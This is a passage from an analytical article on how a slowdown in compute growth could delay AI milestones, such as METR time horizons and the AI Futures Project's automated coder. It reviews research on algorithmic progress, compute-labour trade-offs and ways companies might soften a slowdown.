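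The delay is also much longer than in the 16-hour example because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. The forecast starts in 2025, with shorter horizons, and uses the older seven-month doubling time.

The forecast is sensitive to the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns from extra compute, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

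OpenAI's reported compute plans have risen since September 2025, so the seven-year delay no longer applies to them. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so twice as much compute should eventually give about twice the horizon. If a slowdown had stretched the horizon's doubling time from 7 to 14 months, twice the planned compute would bring a given horizon about 14 months sooner. If the new plans kept compute growing at its old rate throughout, there would be no delay.

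Higher spending may not buy proportionally more compute, though. The forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Scarce memory and higher chip prices could make that assumption too optimistic.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model predicts when companies will have an automated coder, an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. It extends METR's trend using effective compute instead of calendar time. In the model, as in Whitfill and colleagues' work, compute matters for both training and experiments. Progress also depends on human and AI coding and on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

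The model assumes that growth in compute and human labour will slow as companies reach limits in chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The project told a reader that this growth gets slower the further out it projects.

The model gives an idea of how much these limits matter. Its middle estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, is December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the group's earlier model.

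| Change from the earlier model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | About 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

Compute therefore explains up to two of the five years. The first row also includes slower hiring, so compute's own share is smaller.

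A complete stop in compute growth causes a much longer delay if it comes early. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, the automated coder arrives in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late, because two more years of growth have already brought the milestone close.

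These dates are much less certain than they look. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 settings and finds that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. A one-year delay from slower compute and labour growth is small compared with this 21-year range.

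### How much depends on the link between compute and algorithms?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 4x a year, effective compute then grows 14x a year. If compute growth slows to 2x a year but algorithms improve as before, effective compute still grows 7x a year. In logarithmic terms, halving the growth rate of training compute reduces the growth rate of effective compute to 74% of its previous value.

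The table shows what this means for the step from 16 hours to a working month.

| Assumption | If horizons now double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 14 months | 24 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms improve as before | 18 months | 32 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithmic progress also halves | 27 months | 47 months |

The rate of 3.5 times a year is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, the 18 months in the table would fall to about 17 months.

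### Do better algorithms need larger training runs?

An algorithm can depend on compute because researchers need many experiments to find it, or because it helps much more in a large training run than in a small one. In the second case, slower growth in training compute would reduce the benefit even of algorithms researchers have already found.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for the second kind of dependence. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the changes from that period on small models and used estimates for others. Together, these changes accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale.

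They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach an easy performance target, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. For a harder target, which takes more compute, it needed only 1/29. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they could explain a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

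If this is right, much of measured algorithmic progress comes from a few older ideas that help more as training runs grow, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Slower compute growth would then reduce measured progress almost at once.

However, the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. The experiments also leave out better training data and the extra training that turns a basic language model into a reasoning model.

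Some algorithmic gains do appear at small scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three algorithmic changes together made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient to train. That equals about a year of progress at Whitfill and colleagues' estimated rate, but a developer can adopt each change only once.

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so a company with few chips might not have discovered them or benefited much from them.

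Better data is probably a stronger objection. Epoch AI thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner text, synthetic data and distillation. In an early case of distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But someone first had to train the larger model, and producing synthetic data also takes compute.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

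A researcher short of compute can plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and extrapolate the results. How far this can go matters even more if AI systems provide almost unlimited research labour. Economists often describe the trade-off with the formula

research output = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. However much labour a company adds, output cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K.

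If compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and have equal weight, unlimited labour can raise output at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30. When ρ is −1, output can only double. How much a compute bottleneck limits acceleration therefore depends heavily on ρ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the trade-off between staff and compute using spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It looks at how much the companies shifted from staff to compute in response to the falling price of compute relative to wages.

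Labour could easily replace compute in estimates that measured raw compute, but hardly at all in estimates that measured how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company could afford. These experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow, even when each FLOP gets cheaper.

The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that changes over time in the ratio of research to training compute could make the second result badly wrong.

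Recent work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model bottlenecks in experimental compute.

### How could companies soften a slowdown?

A company could give research and training a larger share of its chips. Raising that share from half to three quarters would give them 1.5 times as much compute, equal to about seven months of growth if the company's total compute doubles every year. The company can do this only until it runs out of chips to move, and Epoch AI expects slower growth in total compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments.

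Serving users more efficiently would also help, by freeing chips for research. If serving takes half of a company's chips and becomes twice as efficient, the company can move a quarter of all its chips to research. But it may need those chips to serve more users instead. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Efficiency gains are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses 50% of a chip's potential, which can at most double its speed.

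Leading AI companies have room to gain compute by taking chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share rose from 25% to 50%, their compute would double even if the world added no chips. Other companies would have to give up those chips, and the three would compete with one another for them.

AI that speeds up AI research could make up for slower compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising.

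At 9%, AI assistance still speeds up research but cannot sustain an acceleration on its own. It may also help most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. If so, progress could speed up for a while and then stall when those gains run out.

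AI could also help design better chips, which would increase the compute from each wafer. The AI Futures Project leaves this out of its model, though it thinks hardware improvements could make a substantial difference within a year, even if they take longer than software ones. That seems fast for an entirely new chip, which now takes well over a year to design and produce.

### What can recent trends tell us?

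Progress in 2025 was faster than a strict link with compute would suggest. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the old seven-month trend. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than the old trend in horizons. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

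This is evidence against a simple year-by-year link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show that algorithms can advance without compute. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024, which the AI Futures Project considers a plausible reason for the faster progress. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. Research compute may also have grown while the largest training runs stayed about the same size.

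The evidence from 2026 is no more decisive. Sales of AI chips exceeded the best-known forecast in both years, so the slowdown that would test these models has not yet happened. Compute, the number of researchers, data quality and AI assistance all increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. METR's 16-hour limit adds to the difficulty.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that OpenAI's compute will keep growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. Both they and someone who thinks algorithms hardly need more compute would therefore expect fast progress in 2025 and 2026.
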